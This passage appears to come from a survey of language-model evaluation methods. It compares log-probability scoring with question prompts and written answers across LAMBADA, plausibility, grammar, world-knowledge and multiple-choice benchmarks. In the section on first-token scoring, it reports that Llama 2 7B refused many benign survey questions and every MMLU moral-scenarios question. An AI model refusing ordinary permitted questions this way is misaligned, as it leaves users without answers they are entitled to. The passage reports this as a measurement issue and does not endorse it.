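The products add up to 0.264, so "coffee" now has a probability of 0.144 / 0.264, or about 0.55, and "a" has a probability of 0. The model's predictions about the story are the same as before, and the only new information is the length of the answer.

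Restricting the answer had a large effect on GPT-2's scores. The scores below are for the first 500 test passages in OpenAI's version of the text. For each row, a search program looked for the most probable answer that met that row's restriction.

| Permitted answers | Smaller GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of letters | 27.0% | 41.6% |
| Only words that occur in the passage | 43.0% | 56.6% |
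| Any string of letters, if the text then ends | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, without very common words | 52.2% | 71.0% |

In the first two rows, the answers were often "the", "a", "her" or "and". When the text had to end after the answer, the most common answers became "him", "her", "me" and "it". These pronouns can finish a sentence, but pronouns make up only 0.3 percent of LAMBADA's missing words. The last row excludes stop words, which are very common words such as these pronouns and "the".

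The restrictions differ in how much they help the model. Requiring the text to end after the answer gives the model only information that the human guessers already had. The lists of permitted or excluded words are also based partly on what the dataset contains, so some of the gain comes from the evaluator's knowledge of LAMBADA. Limiting answers to words from the passage also caps the score, because the missing word doesn't appear earlier in up to a fifth of the passages.

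### What a blank adds

Brown and colleagues used the prompt to convey the length of the answer. They put solved examples before each passage and ended the passage with a blank, a full stop and an arrow. In one example, Alice goes to visit her friend, and the word after the arrow is "Bob". The full stop after the blank shows that the sentence ends there, and every solved example has a one-word answer, so a model that picks up the pattern should give little probability to "a" or "hot".

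The table shows the scores of the largest GPT-3 model. The third score comes from the paper's analysis of overlap with the training data.

| Solved examples | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain passage | 76.2% |
| One | Blank | 72.5% |
| Several | Plain passage | 77.8% |
| Several | Blank | 86.4% |

Solved examples without blanks added only 1.6 points to the score for the plain passage. Adding the blanks raised it by another 8.6 points. But with just one example, the score with blanks was lower than the score for the plain passage with no examples. Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognize the pattern. The format also lowered the score of their smallest model by almost 20 percent. A low score in this format can therefore mean that a model failed either to predict the word or to work out the task.

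The format also affects how large GPT-3's progress appears. The previous best score was 68.0 percent. GPT-3 beat it by 18.4 points when the prompt used blanks and several examples, but by 8.2 points on the plain passages.

Later researchers kept both formats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) shows the same LAMBADA passage in plain form and with a blank, and uses the blank for tests with solved examples. Comparing a model's scores with and without examples therefore mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the blank.

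### Two versions of the text

The official LAMBADA text is in lower case, with spaces around punctuation and inside contractions, so "didn't" becomes "did n't". OpenAI prepared a second version with ordinary capitals and punctuation. The LM Evaluation Harness offers both, as lambada_standard and lambada_openai, and has two more tasks for the fill-in-the-blank format. A score labelled only "LAMBADA" could therefore come from any of four set-ups.

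In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested their own models on the official text, OpenAI's version and GPT-3's blank format. They report that the format made a very large difference to performance. They believe some of their LAMBADA results were weak largely because they used the official text in their main experiments.

Askell and colleagues also tested whether a better description of the situation would help. They gave their models a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant. For LAMBADA, the user then asked for a story, and the assistant's reply introduced a draft and continued with the passage. The prompt did not narrow the gap between the text versions, although they had hoped it would.

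Several features of the official text could lower the scores. The text is in lower case, which removes a clue that a word is a name, and nearly half of the missing words are names. A tokenizer may have a single token for " Gabriel" but split " gabriel" into several pieces, each of which must be the model's top choice. The spaces before punctuation marks produce token sequences that are rare in ordinary writing, as a space at the end of a prompt does. Askell and colleagues did not test these features separately.

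*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) compares T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks written as prompts, with T5+LM, the same model before that training.

| Model | Text | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5+LM | Official | Plain passage | 6.2% |
| T0 | Official | Plain passage | 18.7% |
| T0 | Official | Blank | 27.8% |
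| T0 | Version used for GPT-3 | Blank | 40.5% |

For T0, adding the blank raised accuracy by 9.1 points, and changing the text raised it by another 12.7, together more than doubling the score. T5+LM also improved with the GPT-3 version of the text, but only to 10.7 percent. T0 led T5+LM by 12.5 points on plain official passages and by 29.8 points on the GPT-3 version, so the effect of T0's training looks more than twice as large in the second set-up.

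Even at 40.5 percent, T0 was far behind the GPT-3 model of similar size, which scored 72.5 percent. Webson and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their main evaluation, partly because of this discrepancy and partly because the test, unlike their other sentence-completion tasks, doesn't offer a choice of endings. They suspected that GPT-3 had an advantage because its training data contained many of the test passages.

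### Test passages in the training data

Contamination occurs when test items also appear in a model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. Paperno and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the test novels separate from the training novels. But developers of later models trained them on bulk collections of books and web pages, which could include the test novels.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test items from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead looked for test passages that shared a run of 13 words with the training collection, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The search flagged 2,209 of the 5,153 passages, or 43 percent. It covered the whole collection, but GPT-3 trained on only 40 percent of the filtered web documents in it, so some flagged passages may not have been in the data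 the model was trained on.

| Format, with several solved examples | All passages | Flagged passages | Clean passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| Plain passage | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% |

GPT-3 did slightly better on the flagged passages in both formats, by 0.9 and 1.3 points. These differences are about as large as their standard errors (roughly 1.0 and 1.2 points), so they could be due to chance. Brown and colleagues conclude that LAMBADA had substantial genuine contamination with very little effect on the score. They add that the clean passages might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization. They also note that the blank format rules out the simplest kind of memorization, because a model can't just continue a text it has seen.

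These figures do not support contamination as the main reason for T0's lower score. Brown and colleagues report in the GPT-3 paper that 57 percent of the test passages were clean, but Webson and colleagues cite them as estimating that 57 percent appeared in GPT-3's training data. The largest GPT-3 model scored 86.0 percent on the clean passages, so removing the flagged ones would hardly reduce its lead. A difference in training may matter more, because T5+LM started from a model that had learned to restore pieces removed from a text, and it had comparatively little practice at predicting the next word.

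T0's pretraining data appears to contain few of the test passages. Webson and colleagues searched it for exact 16-token matches and found them for 15 of the 5,153 passages. But if they searched with the official text, which is lowercase and has extra spaces, they would have missed copies with normal capitals and punctuation.

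## Reading out a prediction versus asking the model for it

A question prompt makes the task more explicit than a blank at the end of a LAMBADA passage does. Hu and Levy tested whether a model's answers to such questions match the probabilities it assigns to the plain text.

### Four prompts for one item

Hu and Levy used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003). They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for its chat models.

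Hu and Levy tested each model on every item with a direct prompt and three question prompts. The table shows the prompts for the archer sentence. After each prompt, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview".

| Prompt | Request | Text just before the scored word |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | "The archer released the" |
| Simple question | "What word is most likely to come next", with both candidates in brackets | "The archer released the" |
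| Instruction | The same request, starting "Tell me", after a line that casts the model as a writing assistant | "The archer released the" |
| Complex question | "What word is more likely to come next: arrow, or interview?" | "Answer:" |

The simple question and the instruction put the request first, so the model still makes its prediction right after the unfinished sentence. The complex question puts the request after the unfinished sentence, which makes it the least like a direct prompt. Hu and Levy ran each question with the candidates in both orders, so that a preference for the first-named word would not decide the result.

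### From predicting a word to comparing sentences

The archer item belongs to the second of four experiments, which move step by step away from ordinary next-word prediction.

| Experiment | Items | Score with the direct prompt | Score with a question prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Log probability of the true last word | Log probability of the same word |
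| Choice between two words | 395 pairs | Whether the plausible word is more probable | The same comparison |
| Judging one sentence | 735 pairs | Whether the grammatical sentence is more probable | "Yes" against "No" for each sentence |
| Comparing two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same as in the row above | "1" against "2", with both sentences in the prompt |

The news items date from March 2023, after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorized them. The sentence pairs test English grammar, as in "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

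Hu and Levy scored both kinds of prompt by probability, without having any model write an answer. In the first two experiments, they scored the same words for both, so any difference comes from the wording of the task. In the two experiments on sentences, the scored text also changes, from a whole sentence to a short answer such as "Yes" or "1".

The direct prompt gave the best result, or one about as good, in nearly every case. Hu and Levy name a few exceptions. In last-word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question. The two davinci models also did relatively well with the complex question when choosing between two words.

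Hu and Levy also checked whether the two kinds of prompt gave similar results on individual items. For the archer sentence, they would subtract the log probability of "interview" from that of "arrow" after the direct prompt, and do the same after a question. They correlated the two sets of differences across items. The correlation was high for some combinations of task and prompt, but it tended to fall as the prompt became less like plain text and as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences.

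Some of the gap may come from the measures. The last-word experiment records the probability of the exact word, so a model that would begin its reply with a capital letter or a phrase such as "The next word is" gets a lower score even if it would go on to give the right word. In the sentence-judgment experiment, the question is also a harder test than the direct prompt, which requires only that the grammatical sentence be more probable than the ungrammatical one. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" by 3 units of log probability for the grammatical sentence and by 1 unit for the ungrammatical one. The preference for "Yes" is stronger for the grammatical sentence, but the model's answer is "Yes" to both, so only one answer is correct. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences in one question, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

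The results of a small test in Mandarin Chinese only partly matched those in English. As in English, text-davinci-003 gave the correct last word a higher probability with the direct prompt than with the questions. When it compared two sentences, though, it scored about 60 percent with the direct prompt and about 80 percent with the questions. Hu and Levy suggest that OpenAI had optimized the model for English, and that the extra Chinese text in the question helped it process the sentences.

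### Plausible and implausible events

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used newer models and asked them directly about plausibility. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. One dataset was the collection of 395 pairs that contains the archer item. The others came from a set of 391 items in which the two participants in an event swap places.

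| Example of a pair | Accuracy by log probability, six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The actor won the award / the battle | 91–93% | 99% |
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–97% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 71–82% | 95% |

The models also received four question prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four, although their log probabilities separated most of the pairs. Mistral did better, but its score depended heavily on the question. The next table gives Mistral's accuracy on the pairs like the nanny and the boy.

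| Method | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of each sentence | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two numbered sentences | 63% | 84% |
| Answer after reading a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Answer yes or no for each sentence | 14% | 46% |

Chance is 25 percent in the last row, where the model must be right about both sentences. In the rating task a tie counts as a failure, so a model that picked ratings at random would succeed in about 43 percent of cases. The best result in the table, 84 percent, still comes from a question prompt. But Falcon and MPT scored at chance with the same prompt, and an evaluator who had tried only the other three questions would have greatly underestimated Mistral Instruct's ability.

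Kauf and colleagues scored the answers to most questions by probability, but had the models write their ratings. They also compared free and constrained written answers. In the free version, the model wrote up to 20 tokens and a program looked for exactly one permitted number, while in the constrained version the model could write only a permitted number. The two versions gave roughly the same results in both the choice and rating tasks, so failures to follow the answer format do not explain the poor results with question prompts. Constrained greedy decoding gives the same answer as label scoring, so these models lost accuracy in the choice task mainly because of the question, and little because they had to write the answer.

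A second experiment shows that the results of direct measurement also depend on which words are scored. Kauf and colleagues took 100 items in which an earlier sentence can make an odd statement sensible. "The girl had a little beak" is strange after a remark that Anna was a cute child, but reasonable if the girl had dressed up as a canary. When they scored only the unexpected word, such as "beak", the six models gave it a higher probability in the context where it made sense in 90 to 99 percent of the items. When they scored the whole statement, the figure fell to between 76 and 84 percent. The models seem to have adjusted to the unexpected word once it had appeared, and the rest of the statement sometimes became more probable in the wrong context.

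People had judged whether these statements made sense, both with and without the earlier sentence. Kauf and colleagues compared the pattern of those judgments with the models' on a scale where 1 means identical. The log probability of the critical word scored 0.40 to 0.51. Answers to yes-or-no questions scored 0.13 to 0.30 for the instruction-tuned models and about zero for the base models.

### World knowledge, choices and ratings

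In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on basic social, physical and spatial knowledge, using 4,374 items. Each item combines two contexts with two statements. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The statement that the piano is right of Ali fits only the first context, and the statement that it is left of him fits only the second.

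For likelihood-based scoring, let *C₁* and *C₂* be the contexts and *T₁* and *T₂* the statements that fit them. The model earns half a point for each of these conditions:

P(*T₁* | *C₁*) > P(*T₁* | *C₂*)

P(*T₂* | *C₂*) > P(*T₂* | *C₁*)

As in the reversed COPA items, the scored text is the same on both sides, so its length and wording cannot favour either.

Ivanova and colleagues also used two question prompts that the models answered in writing. In the choice task, the model read both contexts and one statement and wrote the number of the context that made more sense. In the rating task, it rated each combination of context and statement from 1 to 5. The prompts included two solved examples, and a program blocked every token except the permitted numbers. The researchers chose this setup because the models performed best with it.

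Falcon 40B Instruct, the best model by log probability, scored 80.1 percent, and people scored 95.1 percent. Log probabilities gave higher accuracy than either question prompt in nearly all cases. The rating results depend strongly on how the evaluator treats ties. Many models wrote the same number for every item, and the main analysis gave half credit for a tie, so these models scored 50 percent. The table shows the results when a tie counted as a failure.

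| Model | Log probability | Ratings, ties count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.5% | 58.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 39.6% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 80.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 19.5% |
| MPT 7B | 73.3% | 2.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 72.3% | 0.3% |

The seven models score within 8 points of one another by log probability, but their scores by strict ratings range from almost 0 to almost 60 percent. The strict rule is hard to meet on a five-point scale because ties count as failures, so random ratings would succeed only 40 percent of the time. Two log probabilities are almost never exactly equal. But a score near zero means that the model hardly ever gave the two contexts different ratings, so it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of pianos or directions.

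The format affected people's responses much less. In a pilot study, one group made choices and another gave ratings, and the two groups' results correlated at 0.96.

These prompts differ from the likelihood test in both the task and how the answer is read, and either or both differences could contribute to the gap. The program allowed only valid numbers, which rules out badly formatted answers as a cause. Ivanova and colleagues used the same set of prompts for all models and note that prompts tailored to each model might do better than log probabilities.

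### Accurate answers that disagree

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with up to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 grammatical pairs and eight question prompts. Some prompts asked which sentence was better or more acceptable, and others asked about the model itself, as in "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" Like Hu and Levy, they took the answers from the model's probabilities, in this case for "1" and "2".

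They averaged each comparison over both orders of the sentences to cancel any preference for one of the answer numbers. Suppose a model favours the grammatical sentence by 1 unit of log probability but also favours the answer "1" by 2 units. With the grammatical sentence first, its margin is 1 + 2 = 3. With it second, its margin is 1 − 2 = −1. The average is 1, the model's preference for the grammatical sentence without the bias.

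Both methods were accurate. The direct prompt did better for models below 70 billion parameters, and the questions did better for larger ones. But the two methods often failed on different items. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate methods would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

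Kappa was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two methods are each right on 90 percent of the pairs, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agree on 86.5 percent (0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.865).

A second experiment returned to word prediction, with 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences, and random strings of words. In one item, the choice was between "marriage" and "fielder" as the last word of a sentence about Van Gogh declaring his love and proposing. On the Wikipedia and news sentences, larger models were almost always right by either method. The nonsense sentences and random strings, which have no correct answer, were used to test whether the two methods still agreed when neither could rely on the meaning of the text, and agreement was again low.

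### Do the answers report the model's own probabilities?

Answering a question such as "Which word are you more likely to produce?" requires a model to report its own predictions. Song and colleagues tested whether models can do this. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

Any two good models will agree on many items, so the comparison has to use a similar model. OLMo 2 provides close matches because its developers released versions trained on the same data in a different order. On the news sentences, the average correlation between answers and direct probabilities was 0.398 when both came from the same OLMo model and 0.395 when they came from two different ones. On the other test sets, the difference was at most about 0.011 in either direction, and none of the differences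 was statistically significant.

The result was similar across all 21 models. The more alike two models' direct probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities, but using the same model for both gave no added advantage. The answers do contain information about language, but Song and colleagues found no sign that a model uses its own next-word probabilities to produce them.

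The earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024) reports a more positive conclusion, that models can learn about themselves through introspection. It describes models trained to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character of an answer to a given request. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts could. They could do this only on simple tasks, and failed when the reply was long, such as a film review.

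Both findings can be true, because the models in *Looking Inward* were trained to predict their own behavior and those in the later study were not. Song and colleagues also argue that the earlier comparison did not control for how similar the models were. If two models differ in many ways, one may predict itself better than the other can simply because the other is a poor match. They acknowledge that their negative result does not rule out introspection elsewhere, such as in larger commercial models.

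### A false-belief test on 41 models

Hu or Kauf took part in all the experiments described so far except *Looking Inward*. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from a separate team. It tests whether models take account of what a character knows. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The text ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct continuation is "garage". In other versions, David sees Marta move it, so the answer is "fridge".

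Trott and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the two places on 192 passages. The 41 open-weight models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy, and the best reached 74.5 percent. People who completed the same passages were correct about 82.7 percent of the time.

They then gave the 21 instruction-tuned models a question, "Where does David think the wine is?", and scored the same two words after the opening of a reply. Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 percent, a small but statistically significant gain. The best models did not improve. The question version also used each model's chat template, so the gain could come from the template, the question or both. At least on this task, asking a question did not lower the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy or reveal an ability that the direct prompt had missed.

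A small change to the unfinished sentence in a direct prompt also shifted the probabilities, even though the prompt contained no question. Models favored the original location more when the passage ended with "thinks" than when it ended with the character looking for the object. People showed the same tendency, and the size of their effect was near the middle of the models' range.

### Competence and performance

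Linguists distinguish competence, a person's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the person uses it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may make a mistake in a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Hu and Levy propose a similar distinction for language models, in which the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to competence and its answers to prompts correspond to performance.

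In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir rejects this kind of distinction, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but extra time would not help a model, because it always computes the same distribution from the same text. Katzir was replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models are better theories of human language than those of Noam Chomsky's school. Hu and Levy report that part of Katzir's evidence came from a prompt asking ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed.

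Hu and Levy accept that the model and the text together fix the distribution, but they argue that asking a question changes the text. They add that solved examples, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors. This weakens the claim that more resources never help, although Katzir could reply that these additions also change the text and therefore the task.

The later results are a problem for both sides. Questions did better than direct probabilities for Mistral Instruct on the nanny pairs, for text-davinci-003 on Chinese sentences and for Song's largest models. That should rarely happen if direct probabilities measure competence and questions measure only imperfect performance, so direct probabilities must contain distortions of their own. Katzir's view has trouble with Mistral Instruct, which scored from 46 to 84 percent on the same pairs depending on the question.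 If all behaviour reflects competence, it is unclear which of these scores describes the model's knowledge of the events.

The evidence does support Hu and Levy's caution about failures on question prompts, and the same caution applies to failures on direct prompts.

### The argument over grammar judgments

The dispute affected a debate about whether language models know grammar. Hu and Levy cite a 2023 preprint by Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and two colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge the grammaticality of uncommon constructions and concluded that it did not understand even common words. In a study later that year, Dentella, Fritz Günther and Leivada tested three models and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward answering yes.

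In a 2024 response, Hu, Levy and three colleagues compared probabilities and argued that models do align with human judgments on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that this applied different standards to people and models, because people had judged each sentence by itself while the models had the benefit of a comparison between two. In related work, they argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

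*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, whose authors include Hu and Levy, explains why no such threshold should exist. In its account, the probability of a sentence *s* depends on the message *m* that a writer wants to express, and on whether the writer expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

P(*s*) = sum over all *m* and *g* of P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

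An ungrammatical sentence can be fairly probable if its message is common. Suppose writers make an error in 1 percent of sentences, and ten different errors are equally likely each time. Each ungrammatical version is then about 1,000 times less probable than the correct one. The table applies this to two invented messages.

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
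| Rare | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Within each row, the grammatical sentence is more probable, so a test that compares the two sentences in each row gives 100 percent accuracy. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence with the rare one, so no probability threshold can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 shows the same effect with real sentences. It gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

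The researchers tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, because both depend on the same message. The difference in log probability within a pair also tended to follow the difference in people's ratings of the two sentences.

To test for a threshold, the researchers pooled all the English sentences and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B were right on about 80 percent of the pairs, but their AUC never exceeded 0.75. Corrections for length and word frequency, including the syntactic log-odds ratio, helped only a little.

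The lack of a threshold is therefore not evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is informative about grammar only when they express nearly the same message, and the probability of a single sentence is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical.

The objection about different standards is only partly answered. People can judge a sentence on its own, but a model's success on pairs of sentences doesn't show that it can do the same. Asking the model would test this more directly, but it would also test whether the model understands the word "grammatical" and can answer questions about it. The researchers give the example of a model whose training text never included that word, which could have learned the same grammar and still be unable to answer.

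## How often the scores agree on multiple-choice questions

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt but took the answers to both from probabilities. Most researchers have used multiple-choice questions to find out how often a probability score and a written answer agree on the same item.

### Why researchers use multiple choice

Written answers to open questions are hard to check. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) note in *Beyond Probabilities* that human raters often prefer long, fluent answers even when they contain errors, and that a language model acting as judge may favour an answer for its length or position. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, every method produces a letter, so researchers can compare the methods question by question.

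A multiple-choice question resembles a cloze item with listed candidates. If the prompt ends with "The correct answer is", the missing word is A, B, C or D. But showing the options steers the model's written answer toward them, so the two scores probably agree less often on sentences with an open blank.

### Ten models and three scores

Lyu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For label scoring, they compared the likelihoods of the option letters after "The correct answer is". For string scoring, they completed the same prompt with each option and took the most likely one. For the generation score, the model wrote a reply. The table shows results for six of the models on MMLU. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which a likelihood score and the written reply gave the same option.

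| Model | Agreement, label | Agreement, string | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, label | Accuracy, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 64.9% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 69.3% | 26.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B-chat | 81.4% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 76.4% | 62.6% | 58.0% | 60.1% | 65.3% |
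| LLaMA-2 70B-chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

Two methods that each picked one of four letters at random would agree on 25 percent of the questions. For LLaMA-1 7B, agreement is no higher than that with either likelihood score. LLaMA-2 70B-chat has the highest agreement, but its answers still differ on 15.5 percent of the questions with label scoring and 28.4 percent with string scoring.

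Two methods can have similar accuracy and still choose different answers on many questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, label scoring and writing differed by only 0.8 points in accuracy but selected different answers on 30.7 percent of the questions. The accuracy gap can't be larger than the share of questions with different answers, but it can be much smaller because questions that only one method gets right offset those that only the other gets right.

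The two methods can agree often and still be wrong. For LLaMA-2 7B, they agreed on 69.3 percent of the questions, but label scoring was right on only 31.8 percent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 37.5 percent. This could happen if the model is biased toward the same letter under both methods.

Agreement also depends on the benchmark. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, agreement between label scoring and writing ranged from 56.3 to 93.4 percent. LLaMA-2 70B-chat scored 81.4 percent on Belebele with string scoring and 79.4 percent in writing, but the two methods chose different answers for about one question in five. On TruthfulQA, agreement between string scoring and writing was below 30 percent for seven of the ten models. The options in TruthfulQA are often whole sentences, so differences in wording and length may have affected the string score.

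One TruthfulQA question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Label scoring selected "Yes", while string scoring and the written reply both selected "You can't". The reply then explained that you can train dogs of any age, which contradicts that answer.

Lyu and colleagues also found that agreement fell when they added one to five worked examples to the prompt, for all four models they tested this way. Agreement and accuracy were both lower in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Swahili than in English.

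### First-token probabilities and written replies

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied only instruction-tuned models. They compared the most probable option letter at the first position of the reply with the option the model chose in its full reply. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used greedy decoding for the main results.

On survey questions, a string-matching program identified the chosen option in only 55 percent of the test replies. The researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B to recognize the choice instead, and it was right 99 percent of the time. With the simpler program, many extraction errors would have looked like disagreements between the scores.

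The next table shows their results on MMLU. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions on which the two answers differ, so it is 100 percent minus the agreement rate.

| Model, instruction-tuned | Mismatch | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
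| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

These mismatches occurred even though the prompt told the models to give only a single letter. The first-token score was lower than the written score for every model, most of all for the two smaller Llama models, which had the most mismatches. Larger Llama 2 models had fewer mismatches. Bondielli and colleagues examine the effect of size on newer models.

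Wang and colleagues also used 414 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions that ask for views on public issues and have no correct answer. Mismatch was as high as 66.2 percent for Llama 2 7B, compared with 13.3 percent for the 70B model.

Refusals caused much of this mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4 percent of the survey questions, either by choosing a listed option called "Refused" or by writing that it could not answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot...". The first token, "As", is not a permitted answer, but an evaluator who compares only the permitted answers will still record one of them.

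Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so it scored zero on its written answers, while the first-token method still recorded an answer to each question. The written score correctly describes what a user would receive, but it doesn't show whether the model could have told the right option from the wrong ones.

The survey results also depended on the example in the prompt. When the prompt showed the answer format with the line "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. Worked examples that help with exam questions can therefore distort a survey, where no answer is correct.

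### Why the first token may not be an answer

An instruction-tuned model often writes an introductory phrase before its choice. The table gives invented probabilities for a question that the model answers with "Sure! The correct answer is C".

| Next token | At the start of the reply | After "Sure! The correct answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 | 0.00 |
| The | 0.080 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.010 | 0.10 |
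| B | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.003 | 0.00 |

At the start of the reply, A is the most probable of the four letters, so first-token scoring selects A. But greedy decoding starts with "Sure", and when the model states its choice, C is much more probable than the other letters. The two methods aren't guaranteed to agree because the most probable first token isn't a candidate and the written answer has several tokens. Likelihood accuracy can therefore fall below generation accuracy, as it did for Llama 2.

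Some of the probability a model gives to "A" as the first token may reflect its use as an article rather than as an option letter. For example, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, point out that a reply could begin "A possible answer could be C".

In a second study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models always began their responses with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". Gemma's first-token answers did not match its written answers on 56.8 percent of MMLU questions. Its first-token answers were correct 30.2 percent of the time, and its written answers 50.8 percent. Reading Llama's second token and Gemma's third instead made the token-based answers slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust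 than the written answers.

In newer models, almost all the probability can fall on one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The most probable first token had an average probability of 97.4 percent for Qwen3.6 27B and 99.5 percent for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B. The base version of Gemma 4 spread its probability more widely.

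Mathematical answers typically open with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", and the choice of opening token may have little effect on the result. When Kim and No made the tuned Gemma model start with its 20th most probable token, accuracy was 96.63 percent, compared with 96.66 percent for the most probable one. These problems have no lettered options, so the figures don't show how probable a letter would be in a multiple-choice test. But if a model also put 99.5 percent of its probability on an opening word in such a test, the four letters could share at most 0.5 percent.

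### Writing the opening for the model

Cappelletti and colleagues tried to fix the problem by writing the start of the model's reply and scoring the option letters after it. Their standard opening was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter, allowing for a space or line break before it. The table shows their results on MMLU.

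| Model, instruction-tuned | Top token is a letter, no opening | Top token is a letter, with opening | Label accuracy, no opening | Label accuracy, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
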